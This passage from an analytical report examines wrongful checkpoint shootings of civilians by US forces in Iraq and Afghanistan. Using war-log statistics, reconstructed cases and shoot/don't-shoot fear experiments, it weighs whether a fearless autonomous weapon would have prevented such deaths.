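General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in Afghanistan in the summer of 2009, made the best-known statement about these shootings while answering a soldier's question in an online meeting with troops. Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* prints the exchange. He said that in more than nine months, he knew of no case in which his troops had hurt someone and the vehicle had turned out to contain a suicide bomb or weapons. He then said, "We've shot an amazing number of people," and added that, to his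 knowledge, none had proved a real threat.

He was speaking only of people who were hit, not of everyone who approached. His spokesman confirmed that he made the remark to get his troops to hold their fire more often. That gave him a reason to stress the harmless cases, but the military's statistics are consistent with his remark.

Ninety-five shootings are enough to put a rough limit on how many attackers there could have been. If one shooting in 20 had really been aimed at an attacker, the chance of 95 in a row without one would be

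0.95⁹⁵ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1 in 100. If the share were 3 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 18. So the true share of attackers was probably no higher than about 3 per cent. This assumes that staff filed a stopped bomber under the same heading as a mistake. They may not have done: a car that exploded when a gunner hit it could easily have gone into the records as a suicide attack.

Chiarelli also gave an example from Iraq in which gunfire stopped an apparent attack. In early 2006, when he was urging gunners to count the heads in a car before firing, a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle that was heading for a control point and turned out to be full of explosives. Chiarelli told Stars and Stripes that it "blew sky high." He thought many people would have died if the soldiers had not fired, and admitted that it was easy for him to recommend counting heads from the safety of a palace.

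The two generals were speaking about different wars, so their statements don't contradict each other. The Iraqi logs list 120 dead insurgents, while McChrystal knew of none in Afghanistan. But any proposal to wait longer before firing must account for cars like the one near Fallujah.

### Why 82 per cent is not the soldiers' error rate

It would be easy to read the war logs as proof that gunners were wrong four times out of five. Among the people they killed, that is about right. But a gunner decides about cars, not about people, and a wrong decision tends to kill more people than a right one. A car bomber usually died alone, whereas marines in Ramadi killed seven people in a single family car in June 2005. Suppose that each harmless car in which someone died held an average of 1.5 dead, and that each insurgent was alone. The 681 civilians would then have been in 454 cars, and about 21 per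 cent of the cars would have held an attacker, not 14 per cent. (The 1.5 is invented, and some of the dead were on foot.)

The share of attackers among those shot also depends on the base rate, the proportion of approaching cars that carry bombs, which the gunner can't control. In the first section's invented example, a gunner fired on 100 of 1,000 cars and nine of them carried bombs, so 91 per cent of the cars he fired on were harmless. If only one car in 1,000 carried a bomb, the same gunner, with the same discrimination and the same threshold for firing, would fire on about 92 harmless cars and at most one bomb. About 99 per cent of the cars he fired on would then be harmless. Different base rates may explain some of the difference between Iraq and Afghanistan, but nobody has the figures to say how much.

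Most importantly, the logs leave out nearly all the cars that gunners judged correctly, because soldiers usually made no record of a driver who slowed down at the first light. Working out how often soldiers shoot harmless people would require a count of all the harmless people who came near them, and nobody kept one.

Suppose that 1,000 harmless vehicles a day across Iraq came close enough to an American post, convoy or patrol for a gunner to consider them, or about 2.2 million over six years. The logs record 2,899 civilians killed or wounded, so soldiers would have hit someone in at most about one in 750 of those vehicles. A machine that wrongly fired on one in 100 would have fired on 22,000, so it could be much more dangerous than the frightened soldiers it replaced. The traffic figure is a guess and may be far too low, in which case the soldiers' error rate was even lower.

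Among approaches that worried soldiers enough to make them react, there were 681 civilian deaths in the 13,963 incidents logged, an error rate of about five per 100. This is close to the 5 per cent in the eight-week count of 2006. Most of these encounters ended without anyone dying, which suggests that the warning steps usually worked.

Attackers were rare even in this group. The 120 dead insurgents amount to fewer than one per 100 incidents. A senior military intelligence source told Reuters that fewer than 2 per cent of about 4,000 incidents in 2005 had involved an actual threat. Reuters could not confirm this, but the percentage is in the same range. A person or machine that has to find one or two attackers among 100 suspicious drivers will raise many false alarms unless it is extremely good at telling attackers from civilians.

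### Bombers who left no record

These counts can't show how many bombings the shootings prevented. A bomber who sees a well-guarded checkpoint and drives somewhere else never appears in them, and one who turns back at a warning shot can't be told apart from a lost driver. If a bomber gets through and detonates the bomb, the surviving soldiers will probably report a suicide attack, not an escalation of force. Channel 4 News found 13 coalition troops killed in escalation-of-force incidents over the six years. Comparing those deaths with the 681 civilian deaths doesn't measure the danger to troops, because the gunners were shooting to keep troop deaths low and because attacks they failed to stop may be filed elsewhere.

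Nobody can tell from the logs whether few or many people would have died if soldiers had waited two more seconds before firing, so both sides of the argument about autonomous systems are short of evidence.

### Deaths nobody reported

Civilian deaths are missing from the records too. An army major who served in Iraq in 2004 says in *Few Troops Tried For Killing Civilians* (White, Lane and Tate, 2006) that many shootings deserved investigation but that nobody had wanted to "report them higher". He was not speaking only of checkpoint shootings. Court records don't help either, because by August 2006 no shooting at an American checkpoint had led to a homicide prosecution.

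Soldiers sometimes did not know that they had shot someone. The Los Angeles Times' *Close and deadly contact* describes a wounded teenager who slipped into a grocery shop and whose relatives took him to hospital, so the troops probably never learned that they had hit him. Soldiers in a convoy that fires and keeps driving may know even less about whom they hit.

There is also direct evidence that the database behind the logs was incomplete. ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, a collection that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained under freedom of information law, includes a compensation claim by an Iraqi woman in Baghdad who said that US forces had fired on a car and killed her husband and two sons. Army staff apparently couldn't find the incident in their records. One claim isn't enough to establish how common such omissions were, and her account may have been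 mistaken, but aides to American commanders later acknowledged that the military had probably undercounted civilian casualties in general, according to Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's numbers don't add up, U.S. says*.

These figures mostly leave out shootings by other forces. The US military seldom recorded shootings by Iraqi troops, who took over more and more of the checkpoints, so part of the drop in recorded incidents after 2007 only reflects that handover. The Afghan military statistics leave out shootings by private security contractors guarding convoys. All of these figures cover two wars, up to 2010, so they don't show how often soldiers elsewhere have made the same mistake since. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis recommended in 2013 that the US military keep its counting procedures ready for use, so that it would have such data from the start of the next war.

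### Who decided that the dead man was an insurgent

The unit that fired usually wrote the report, and it had an interest in reporting that it had shot the right person. Its members could also be mistaken. After a shooting in Tal Afar in January 2005, a log recorded the six children in the car as unharmed, but Channel 4 News found that a bullet had paralysed one of them. A log on the killings in Haditha, which did not happen at a checkpoint, listed a bomb as the cause of death of 15 civilians whom American soldiers had shot, according to Christian Science Monitor's *Five bombshells from WikiLeaks Iraq war documents*.

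Units rarely went back to correct a report. Al Jazeera describes a 2007 case in Baghdad in which soldiers hit a car with a heavy machine gun and it burst into flames. The soldiers reported ammunition exploding inside, but the dead were apparently a couple with two children, and the unit did not try to identify them.

Formal investigations had similar weaknesses. In one of the ACLU's files, an officer found that a fatal shooting was within the rules of engagement, but according to a handwritten note on the same page, the soldiers had not used proper escalation of force. The file contains no statements from Iraqi witnesses. Lawyers who spoke to Gaston (2017) about Afghanistan said that shootings justified as self-defence were harder to investigate, partly because of deference to what soldiers said they had perceived.

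These errors probably make the civilian share look too low, because a soldier has more reason to call a dead civilian an insurgent than the reverse. But an insurgent killed while scouting a checkpoint in an empty car would look like a civilian, even under McChrystal's test of whether the vehicle held a bomb or weapons.

Unless the labels are very wrong, most of the people whose deaths these reports record were civilians. If all 120 "insurgents" were really civilians, civilians would make up 96 per cent of the recorded deaths. If one in ten of the "civilians" was really an insurgent, the civilian share would fall to 74 per cent.

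## What went wrong in the shootings that were investigated?

The best evidence on why soldiers fired comes from a few shootings that journalists, human rights researchers or government investigators reconstructed afterwards. Four accounts from Iraq are detailed enough to work out roughly what each side could see and how many seconds it had to react. These cases are not a fair sample, since three became well known only because they involved a news photographer, a foreign official or a local journalist.

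### Al-Slaikh, August 2003

On the evening of 7 August 2003, American artillery soldiers had blocked the main street of al-Slaikh, a district of Baghdad, with armoured vehicles and were searching homes and shops for weapons. At about 9.15 pm a transformer blew nearby. The street was dark, though nobody established whether the transformer was the cause. The following month, Human Rights Watch learned from interviews with survivors and neighbours that the soldiers had fired on two cars.

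Saif al-Azawi, a 20-year-old student, was driving two friends home fast with loud music playing. The light was on inside his car, which would have made a dark street even harder to see. A soldier shouted "Stop!" and another fired warning shots at the ground. Saif drove on past the checkpoint, and the soldiers shot him dead. A man watching from his tyre shop thought Saif had been afraid of hijackers. One of the friends said nobody in the car had seen a sign or a soldier before the shooting began.

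Behind them, Adil al-Kawwaz was driving his pregnant wife and four children home from her parents' house. His wife, Anwar Jawad, said the soldiers' vehicles showed no lights and the family was about 100 metres away when bullets began to hit the car. The man in the tyre shop also said the soldiers gave the family no warning. Al-Kawwaz and three of the children died. Nobody recorded the car's speed, but at 40 km/h it would have taken about nine seconds to reach the soldiers.

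Human Rights Watch quotes no soldier who was there, so what the soldiers feared is unknown. They had just seen one car drive through their post and may have taken the next for part of the same attack, or they may have fired because others were firing. Saif's friend remembered several minutes of automatic fire from more than two guns, and a bullet hit a neighbour in the leg. The military called the deaths regrettable and found that the soldiers had acted within the rules of engagement.

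A Human Rights Watch researcher who re-examined the case for the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Civilians Fall Victim to Hair Triggers* concluded that al-Kawwaz could not see the soldiers and did not understand that he was supposed to stop. A calmer gunner might have waited and spared the family, but a lamp in the road might also have saved them.

### Tal Afar, January 2005

At dusk on 18 January 2005, after curfew had begun, about a dozen American soldiers were walking up a boulevard in Tal Afar, a northern town where US forces had fought insurgents a few days before. *Why did they shoot us . . . we were just going home?*, by the photographer Chris Hondros, describes what happened when a car came towards them.

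Someone called out that the car was coming when it was about 100 metres away. Hondros then lost sight of it but could hear its engine, a high whine that sounded to him like acceleration. When it was perhaps 50 yards away, someone shouted "Stop that car!" and, at about the same moment, someone fired what sounded like warning shots. Perhaps less than a second later, many soldiers opened fire, and they kept firing as the car rolled into the intersection. Hussein and Camille Hassan were dead in the front seats. Six children were in the back, and a teenage girl kept shouting that they had only been going home.

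The military's account includes more warnings. According to American Forces Press Service's *Iraqis Killed Attempting to Drive Through Military Patrol* (2005), published the next day, the soldiers used hand signals before they fired, and the car "tried to speed through" the patrol. The log entry that Channel 4 News published also records visual signals, followed by a shot at a front tyre. Hondros describes no hand signals, but he may have missed them. The driver may have missed them too, because hand signals are hard to see at dusk from 50 metres or more.

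Nobody recorded the car's speed. At 50 km/h it would have covered 100 metres in about seven seconds and the last 50 yards in a little over three. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a driver who heard the first shots at 50 yards would have needed about 35 metres to stop, and would have stopped about 11 metres from the patrol. But if Hondros is right about the timing, everyone opened fire within the 1.5 seconds Hassan needed to react, before the soldiers could have seen whether he was going to stop.

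Of the four cases, this one best fits the argument for a machine that can risk waiting. With one more second, the soldiers might have seen the car slowing down, but a possible bomb would also have been 14 metres closer to a dozen men on foot. A robot walking well ahead of them could have taken that risk in their place. However, Hondros doesn't say that the soldiers were frightened. He calls troops on such evening patrols extra-vigilant and professional, and the overlapping shots suggest that some of the men were reacting to the first shots rather than to anything the driver did.

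The military's first statement, like the log, wrongly described all six children as unharmed. A bullet had hit one of them, 11-year-old Rakan Hassan, in the spine and left him paralysed. Hondros had watched a medic bandage a boy, probably Rakan, who was bleeding from the small of his back, and Hondros thought the wound looked superficial. The army may therefore have honestly misjudged how badly the boy was hurt, but its medic knew that night that he was wounded.

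### The Calipari roadblock, March 2005

Shortly before 9 pm on 4 March 2005, American soldiers at a roadblock fired on a car heading to Baghdad airport in the rain. They killed the Italian agent Nicola Calipari and wounded both the agent who was driving and Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist Calipari had just freed from kidnappers. The US and Italian governments each published a report, and The Christian Science Monitor compared them point by point.

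The two governments agreed about much of the background. The soldiers were tired and preoccupied. They had set up the roadblock so that the US ambassador could drive past safely. This normally took 10 to 15 minutes, but they had been there for more than an hour. Their warning signs were in storage. At 8 pm they had asked to leave, but their superiors told them to stay. At 8.30 they heard that the ambassador would pass in 20 minutes, but he had already reached the airport by 8.10. If that message had been right, the roadblock would probably have been gone before the Italians arrived.

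The soldiers had good reason to be afraid. Insurgents had attacked that spot 13 times in four months, and two days earlier they had killed two soldiers at a similar point on the same road. According to the Italian report, the gunner, Mario Lozano, was thinking of his young daughters as he frantically counted the seconds and tried to work out the car's speed. Lozano later told the New York Post, as Editor & Publisher reported, "If you hesitate, you come home in a box." He was facing trial by then and had a strong motive to present the shots as unavoidable. But the detail about his daughters dates from the time of the inquiry and is the clearest evidence of fear in any of the four cases.

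The governments disagreed about the car's speed. The gunners thought it was doing more than 50 miles an hour, and another soldier, a New York policeman trained to estimate speeds, put it at about 50 even after the warning shots. The driver and Sgrena said he had been going at about 70 km/h (43 miles an hour) and had slowed down for a large puddle and again for the junction. The Italian investigators noted that the soldiers' estimates ranged from 50 to 80 miles an hour and thought emotion had affected them. The gunners first saw the car at 140 metres, so at those speeds they would have had between 3.9 and 6.3 seconds before it reached them.

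The accounts of the warnings also conflict. According to the US report, the soldiers shouted and shone a light before they fired warning shots. Lozano said in CBS News' *Another View From Iraq's Deadly Checkpoint* that Iraqi civilians knew a big spotlight meant "stop". According to the Italian report, as described by RFE/RL, the car stopped as soon as the light hit it, and gunfire followed without further warning. Sgrena told reporters, in remarks broadcast by PBS, that there had been no alert at all.

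The driver said that the light and the gunfire came only seconds apart. This could fit the American account, because the whole approach lasted only a few seconds. The gunner could have followed each step in the right order and the driver could still have felt that he got no warning.

An American soldier also reported that the driver told him, in Spanish, that he had heard shots, panicked and sped up to get to the airport. The Italians replied that the soldier had misunderstood. If the soldier understood correctly, the warning shots made the driver behave more like an attacker. Nobody can establish what the driver said or how fast he was going. The soldiers moved the vehicles almost at once without marking where the car had stopped, and Human Rights Watch (2005) criticised them for destroying the unit's duty logs.

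Lozano's description of the post may explain more than the argument about speed does. He told the New York Post that anyone inside 100 metres was already in the danger zone and that "you gotta take them out". If he shone the light at 140 metres, a driver doing 50 miles an hour who braked as fast as he could would have needed 69 metres and stopped 71 metres from the post. At the 70 km/h that the Italians gave, he would have needed 56 metres and stopped at 84. Either way, a driver who obeyed the signal would have stopped inside the danger zone. Both stopping distances are for a dry road, and it was raining. The drivers who had turned back earlier that evening had presumably been going more slowly.

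*Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (American Forces Press Service, 2005) reported that US investigators found the death of Calipari, an Italian officer, to be a "tragic accident" without negligence and recommended no disciplinary action. Italian investigators found no sign that the US soldiers had meant to kill him, but concluded that stress, inexperience and fatigue had played a part, according to CBS News' *Italy Chides U.S. Soldiers*.

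Whether the soldiers were inexperienced is debatable. They had been in Iraq for four months and had carried out more than 1,000 traffic controls. But this was a "blocking position", where soldiers turn cars away without searching them, and Human Rights Watch found in the Pentagon's report that nobody had trained them for that before they arrived in Iraq. The written procedures didn't cover it either, so the soldiers used informal ones passed from unit to unit. A machine programmed with Lozano's distances wouldn't have felt fear, but it would probably have fired too.

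### Amiriyah, June 2005

Yasser Salihee was a doctor in Baghdad who also reported for an American newspaper chain. He had worked as a translator for NPR, the US public radio network, whose reporters later reconstructed his death (NPR, 2006). On the morning of Friday 24 June 2005, he drove out for a haircut in his neighbourhood, Amiriyah.

An American patrol and some Iraqi soldiers had just stopped at an intersection there. A sniper had seriously wounded a man from the same unit at that intersection the day before. After another shot, most of the Americans hurried into a building, while Staff Sergeant Joe Romero and another soldier, Christian Jones, kept watch on the street. Salihee's car was about 100 metres away and coming at 30 to 40 miles an hour. NPR estimated that Romero had about six seconds to react.

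By Romero's account, he and Jones waved and pointed their weapons, stepped into the middle of the street and fired warning shots. Romero shot towards the bonnet and Jones hit a tyre, but the car kept coming. The driver, a man alone in a white car, fitted the profile of a suicide bomber. He seemed to be crouching, and his hands weren't up. Romero shot him in the head when the car was 25 to 30 metres away.

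An ice-seller standing nearby told NPR that the first shot killed Salihee, and that he was braking when it hit him. At least one other Iraqi witness agreed about the first shot. A clothing-store owner heard three shots, the first as the car tried to stop. He also said that the car was coming very fast, and that two children in the street had shouted a warning to the driver. Iraqi police noted a skid mark behind the car, which supports the accounts that Salihee braked but doesn't show whether he started before or after the first shot.

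Whether Romero could have waited depends a good deal on whether Salihee was already braking. At the assumed braking rate, a car needs 23 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour and 13 metres from 30. If Salihee was braking when Romero fired, the car would have stopped just short of Romero. Half a second of hard braking slows a car by about 8 miles an hour, which a radar would easily measure but a man watching the car head-on might not notice. Romero did notice Salihee crouch, but someone who has just heard shots hit his car is likely to crouch whether or not he is a bomber.

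Fear may have contributed, but the evidence is mixed. Four other members of the patrol told NPR that they were edgy that morning, but Romero spoke of the "rush" he had lived for and said he had done what he needed to do. Even a machine without fear could not have waited indefinitely, because the Iraqi soldiers, the shopkeepers and the two children were all close enough for a car bomb to kill them.

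Major Andre Vige, who investigated for the army, found the shooting justified and told NPR that Salihee would still be alive if he had been more alert. Vige interviewed three Iraqi witnesses, one of whom said Salihee hadn't been paying attention, while the other two said he had stopped. Salihee's brother pointed out that Vige's own diagrams put Romero at the side of the road, where a driver might not have seen him.

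### The 154 army files

Thomas Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*, looked for patterns in a much larger set of cases, 154 declassified incident reports from the American Civil Liberties Union's collection. He paid particular attention to how soldiers described the moments before they fired. The collection covers patrols and convoys as well as fixed posts. It is not a random sample either, because it consists of incidents that the army investigated and then released.

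Soldiers had mistaken ordinary behaviour for a threat. They shot a man who was wandering in the road holding a potato, which they thought was a grenade. They pursued and shot a driver who had made a "suspicious U-turn" as he approached a checkpoint. In other reports, people had driven too fast, drifted into the wrong lane, avoided eye contact or become agitated when soldiers stopped them, according to *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the study.

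Investigators wanted the facts, but the soldiers also wrote about bad feelings, gut instincts and a tense atmosphere. Gregory argues that a soldier at a checkpoint often senses danger and reacts, rather than reasoning from the rules to a decision. He calls this an "affective judgement". Assumptions about gender and race shape what the soldier senses, and being a man of military age was enough to make troops uneasy, particularly where there had been earlier attacks. Gregory therefore doubts that stricter rules of engagement alone would prevent many of these deaths.

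An American infantry commander wrote in April 2003, in a report that Human Rights Watch reproduced, that his men had gone on checkpoint duty without training less than 48 hours after their first battle. They had just fought dark-skinned men in civilian clothes, he explained, and now found it hard to trust other men who fit that description.

Military age is close to useless as a clue, because most insurgents were men of that age, but so, presumably, were most of the drivers. In February 2005, soldiers near the Kalsu base were on alert after a car bombing at a mosque. They fired on four cars that ignored a loudspeaker, killing three men and wounding four in the lead car. The ACLU collection records that all seven were between 25 and 35. They had an empty coffin on the roof and no weapons. Car bombers usually travelled alone, so the presence of seven men should have counted as evidence that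 the car was harmless.

Gregory shows convincingly that soldiers had these feelings, but less convincingly that the feelings made them fire. A soldier writing a sworn statement knows he has to explain why he perceived a threat, and citing a bad feeling helps him do so. A bad feeling may also be suspicion rather than fear for one's life, and a machine trained on soldiers' past decisions could have the equivalent of suspicion.

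### Within the rules

Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 of the 154 incidents, or 77 per cent, and had violated them in five. The findings in another 16 were missing or blacked out, and Gregory's summary does not classify the remaining 14. Excluding the 16 incidents with missing or blacked-out findings, the share within the rules is 86 per cent.

One reason for the high figure is that investigators heard mostly one side. In its descriptions of individual files, the ACLU repeatedly notes that nobody took statements from Iraqi witnesses. The purpose of the investigations is another reason. Major John Dunlap, the chief legal officer of the brigade responsible for both the Calipari and the Salihee shootings, told NPR that they were meant to establish whether soldiers had followed the rules and what lessons there were to learn, and were not criminal inquiries.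 His brigade looked into about 40 serious incidents in its year in Iraq. He said that "rule number one is to come home alive" and that he did not want soldiers to expect an investigation every time they fired.

The rules themselves also gave troops wide latitude to use force. One night in 2005, a patrol near Kalsu saw a dump truck parked beside a road. Car bombs had recently killed two soldiers, and the troops had new orders to err on the side of their own safety at all times. From 200 metres away, they shone a spotlight on the truck, shot out its tyres, fired to one side of it and fired into the engine. Then they heard screaming. Ali Salem Gaber, 22, had been shot in both legs and died within minutes. This is apparently the case in which, according to Gregory, the driver had fallen asleep in his cab.

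The soldiers had kept their distance, and the truck wasn't moving. Nothing in the ACLU's description suggests panic. They followed their orders step by step and killed a man who was asleep. The investigating officer found no violation, but he recommended changing the procedure and giving patrols bullhorns, because someone 200 metres away may not hear a shout.

In 119 of these incidents, the investigators found no broken rule. Unless they were far too lenient, Arkin's ethical governor would have allowed most of the shots if it had worked from the same rules. It could have stopped more of them only with stricter rules or a higher firing threshold, and a commander can give soldiers stricter rules too.

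In another case in the files, one group of soldiers relied on another's mistake. In October 2005 a convoy turned left at dusk and came upon other American or allied troops firing at a slow-moving car. The soldiers in the convoy thought they saw muzzle flashes from the car and joined in. The driver and both passengers, all unarmed, died. The investigating officer reasoned that if friendly forces were already shooting at someone, they must have identified him as an enemy.

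### Why drivers kept coming

Veterans told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic about innocent reasons drivers didn't stop, such as bad brakes or missing glasses. Most of these reasons came from a single interviewee each, so it's unclear which was most common. The key question for a machine is whether more time would have changed the outcome, and the answer depends on why the driver didn't stop.

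More time helps most when a driver hasn't noticed the signal, perhaps because he is on the phone or playing music, since the gunner can repeat it or try a stronger one. More time helps less if the driver cannot perceive the signal at all. One morning in May 2006, marines at a newly set-up checkpoint saw a car pass a long queue of traffic and come towards them at about 60 miles an hour. At 300 metres they waved red flags and fired a flare. At 100 metres they fired a tracer round in front of the car and then shot at its wheels. At 75 metres they fired into the grille and then, with a heavy machine gun, at the car itself.

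If the car kept its speed, about eight seconds passed between the flags and the machine gun, far longer than Hassan had. The driver's wife, who survived, said that he had very poor eyesight and that they were on their way home from their son's funeral. The marines had gone through a long series of warnings, but nearly all of them were visual, so a siren might have helped more than waiting longer.

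Other drivers notice a signal and misread it. In October 2005, soldiers were putting up barriers near a polling station at night when a car approached. They waved and called out in Arabic through a loudspeaker, and the driver turned his headlights off. They shone a laser and fired a warning shot, and he turned his headlights on full. He may have thought his headlights were bothering them. He kept driving at a steady speed, and they shot him.

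A driver whose brakes have failed may understand the signal but can't stop. From the front, his car looks like a car bomb, and waiting doesn't make it look any different. A machine could spare him only if it stood far enough from other people to let the car roll past or run into it.

Some people have a reason to keep going. One log published by Channel 4 News describes a doctor who, according to an unconfirmed report, was taking a pregnant woman to hospital in 2007. The gunner fired three warning shots and then four at the engine. The car pulled over, but the doctor had been close to the line of fire and died of his wounds. A machine might have saved him by aiming better, but that advantage is unrelated to fear.

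Soldiers' fear of dying explains the shootings least well when drivers were trying to get away. Fleeing may make a driver look guilty, but a car bomb moving away from soldiers is not about to kill them. In another log, a patrol signalled to a car with a laser and a spotlight. The car stopped abruptly and reversed away at speed. The patrol followed and shot at the engine, and when the car kept reversing, the soldiers killed the driver. His two passengers later said that there had been no warning and that the soldiers had rammed the car. In both accounts, the driver was moving away from the soldiers, as was the man who made the U-turn.

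### What a machine without fear would change

The table lists the main causes in these cases. It assumes a machine that is no better than a soldier at telling attackers from harmless people but has no life of its own to protect.

| Cause | Clearest example | Effect of a fearless machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being killed | The gunner at the Calipari roadblock | Removes it at the gun | Commanders may still set a low firing threshold to protect soldiers nearby |
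| A post that drivers cannot see | The Kawwaz family in al-Slaikh | Leaves it | Drivers need lights, signs and speed bumps |
| A signal that the driver misses or misunderstands | The driver who switched his headlights off and on | Reduces it | The machine can wait and signal again, if nobody is close to it |
| Mechanical failure | Drivers with faulty brakes | Mostly leaves it | Waiting reveals nothing, though a machine on its own could let the car come |
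| A permissive rule | The man in the parked truck | Leaves it | The machine would follow the same rule |
| Assumptions about who is dangerous | The seven men with the coffin | Leaves it, or reduces it | It depends on what its designers teach it |
| Other people's fire taken as proof | The convoy at dusk | Reduces it | Only if the machine ignores other guns |

These records are not enough to put a percentage on the first row, partly because most of the shootings had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the death. Suppose that in 100 wrongful shootings the gunner was frightened in 60, the driver could not see the post in 70, and both were true in 40. If each cause was necessary wherever it occurred, calm gunners would have prevented 60 of the shootings and better lighting would have prevented 70. These figures add up to more than 100 because 40 of the shootings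 are counted in both.

The investigators asked whether a soldier had reasonably perceived a threat. They did not measure fear, and the answer could be the same for a frightened soldier as for a calm one. When two governments examined the same gunner, the Italians named stress as a probable cause, while the Americans did not find him at fault. The al-Slaikh shooting looks most like panic, but there is no account from the soldiers to check that impression against.

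The biggest gap in the investigation files is that, like the war logs, they include almost no soldiers who didn't fire. Estimating how much fear raises the chance of a wrongful shooting would require knowing how often frightened and calm soldiers fired when similar cars approached.

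## What does fear do to the decision to shoot?

Unlike the army's investigators, experimenters can count the people who held their fire as well as those who shot, and they know for certain who was an attacker. In a typical experiment, attackers and harmless people appear on a screen, and police officers or soldiers have a moment to decide whether to shoot. They do this once in relative safety and once when they may get a painful shock or a pellet in the leg.

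Two figures show what fear has changed: the share of attackers a person shoots (H) and the share of harmless people he shoots (F). If fear raises both, it has lowered his firing threshold. If it raises F while H stays the same or falls, it has worsened his discrimination. Psychologists usually calculate two scores from these shares:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. The score d′ measures how well a person tells attackers from harmless people, where 0 is guessing and 3 is close to perfect. The score c measures the threshold for shooting, and a lower c means that the person shoots more readily. Someone who shoots 84 per cent of attackers and 16 per cent of harmless people has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If fear moves those shares to 93 and 31 per cent,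 the person still tells the two groups apart equally well, with a d′ of 2, but c drops to −0.5 and about twice as many harmless people are shot.

### Police officers facing a cannon

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 Dutch police officers. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a detailed summary of the work, the officers had served for 15 years on average. They stood five metres from a life-size screen on which suspects suddenly appeared from behind objects. Some suspects drew a gun and fired, and others showed empty hands and surrendered. Each officer went through 48 trials with an air cannon switched off and 48 with it switched on. The cannon fired only in trials with a gunman, shooting plastic projectiles at the officer's legs and hitting each officer five to seven times.

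The officers shot 18.3 per cent of surrendering suspects when the cannon was on, up from 11.8 per cent when it was off, a rise of about 55 per cent. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, overstates this rise as "nearly doubling". The anxious officers also shot real gunmen slightly sooner, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493, and less accurately, hitting with 78 per cent of their shots instead of 84.

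Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, and anxiety barely changed where they looked or for how long. The wrongful shots came 80 to 100 milliseconds earlier than correct shots at gunmen, probably too early for the officer to have recognized what the suspect was holding. Many officers said afterwards that when the cannon was on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them fire. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted on what they expected to see, which in this report's terms means that fear lowered their firing threshold.

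Their eyes may have been unaffected only because the task gave them so little time to look around. In an earlier Dutch experiment with just seven officers, which Li and Cui also review, anxious officers blinked three times as often and lowered their heads. Their eyes were shut for 2.6 per cent of the task, up from 0.7 per cent. That is a small loss of sight, but at the wrong moment it would make officers worse at telling who is a threat.

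In 2015 the same group reported that 57 officers shot 9.7 per cent of harmless suspects under low threat and 16.5 per cent under high threat, and three weeks of training did not narrow the gap. In another of the reviewed experiments, regular officers became clearly more anxious when someone shot back, but this hardly happened to members of arrest teams, whose aim stayed as good as before.

### A suspect who keeps coming

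A gunner watching a car has to decide when to fire as well as whether to. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) describes a companion experiment that comes closer to this decision. A suspect walked towards police officers with either a plastic knife or an electric one. The officers either fired or called out at the moment they would fire, and also judged how far away the suspect was.

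Officers who actually fired did so earlier when the knife was electric. Their judgements of distance were the same with both knives, so fear had again lowered their threshold for shooting. It made them less willing to let the suspect come close, but didn't make him look closer. Every suspect had a knife, so the experiment couldn't test how well officers told armed suspects from unarmed ones.

The officers thought the suspect was closer than he was, whichever knife he carried. Soldiers may make the same mistake with cars. A machine with a rangefinder would not, but that advantage has nothing to do with fear. The officers who only called out when they would shoot did not call out earlier when the knife was electric. So a soldier who says in a classroom how long he would wait before shooting may sincerely believe he would wait longer than he actually would on the road.

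### Soldiers wearing shock belts

American army researchers have run similar tests on soldiers. In *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress*, Spangler, Gamble and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 25 men who stood in a simulator with a carbine while figures popped up in pairs around them for two seconds. In half the trials both figures were harmless, and in the other half one held a pistol. Whenever a soldier made a mistake, his belt either vibrated or gave him an electric shock.

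The soldiers wrongly shot in 12 per cent of the harmless trials when mistakes brought a vibration, and in 16 per cent when they brought a shock. Spangler and colleagues analysed only the harmless trials in this comparison, so the rise could have come from a lower threshold for shooting, worse discrimination between harmless and threatening targets, or both.

The experiment most like a checkpoint is in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024). Virtual figures in camouflage walked towards each of 79 American soldiers, who had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. The soldiers could tell them apart only by their camouflage pattern, and the researchers made some figures ambiguous by blending the two patterns.

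| | Enemies shot | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern, vibration | 64% | 11% |
| Clear pattern, shock | 82% | 12% |
| Ambiguous pattern, vibration | 81% | 29% |
| Ambiguous pattern, shock | 77% | 27% |

Under threat of shock, the soldiers decided when the figure was about 5 per cent farther away, and they were less confident. But the threat didn't significantly change their ability to tell friends from enemies or their threshold for shooting. Ambiguity mattered much more. It made friends harder to tell from enemies and also lowered the threshold, so when the soldiers couldn't see clearly, they leaned towards shooting whether or not they faced a shock.

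This is weaker evidence against an effect of fear than it looks. The belt raised the soldiers' heart rates a little, but they did not report more anxiety, and Cantelon and colleagues doubt that it frightened them much. Each soldier also judged only 15 figures per session, so the percentages are rough. *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance* (Forse, Beckner and colleagues, 2025) used the same task with 25 soldiers. Those who usually coped with stress by accepting a bad situation told friends from enemies better than those who tended to disengage from it.

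### Does fear blur or sharpen the view?

Karin Roelofs and her colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands study freezing, in which a threatened person or animal stops moving and its heart slows. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019), 22 civilians and 54 police recruits lay in a brain scanner and faced two opponents. They had to press a button to shoot if an opponent drew a gun and hold back if he drew a phone. A mistake or a slow response could bring a shock with one opponent but not the other.

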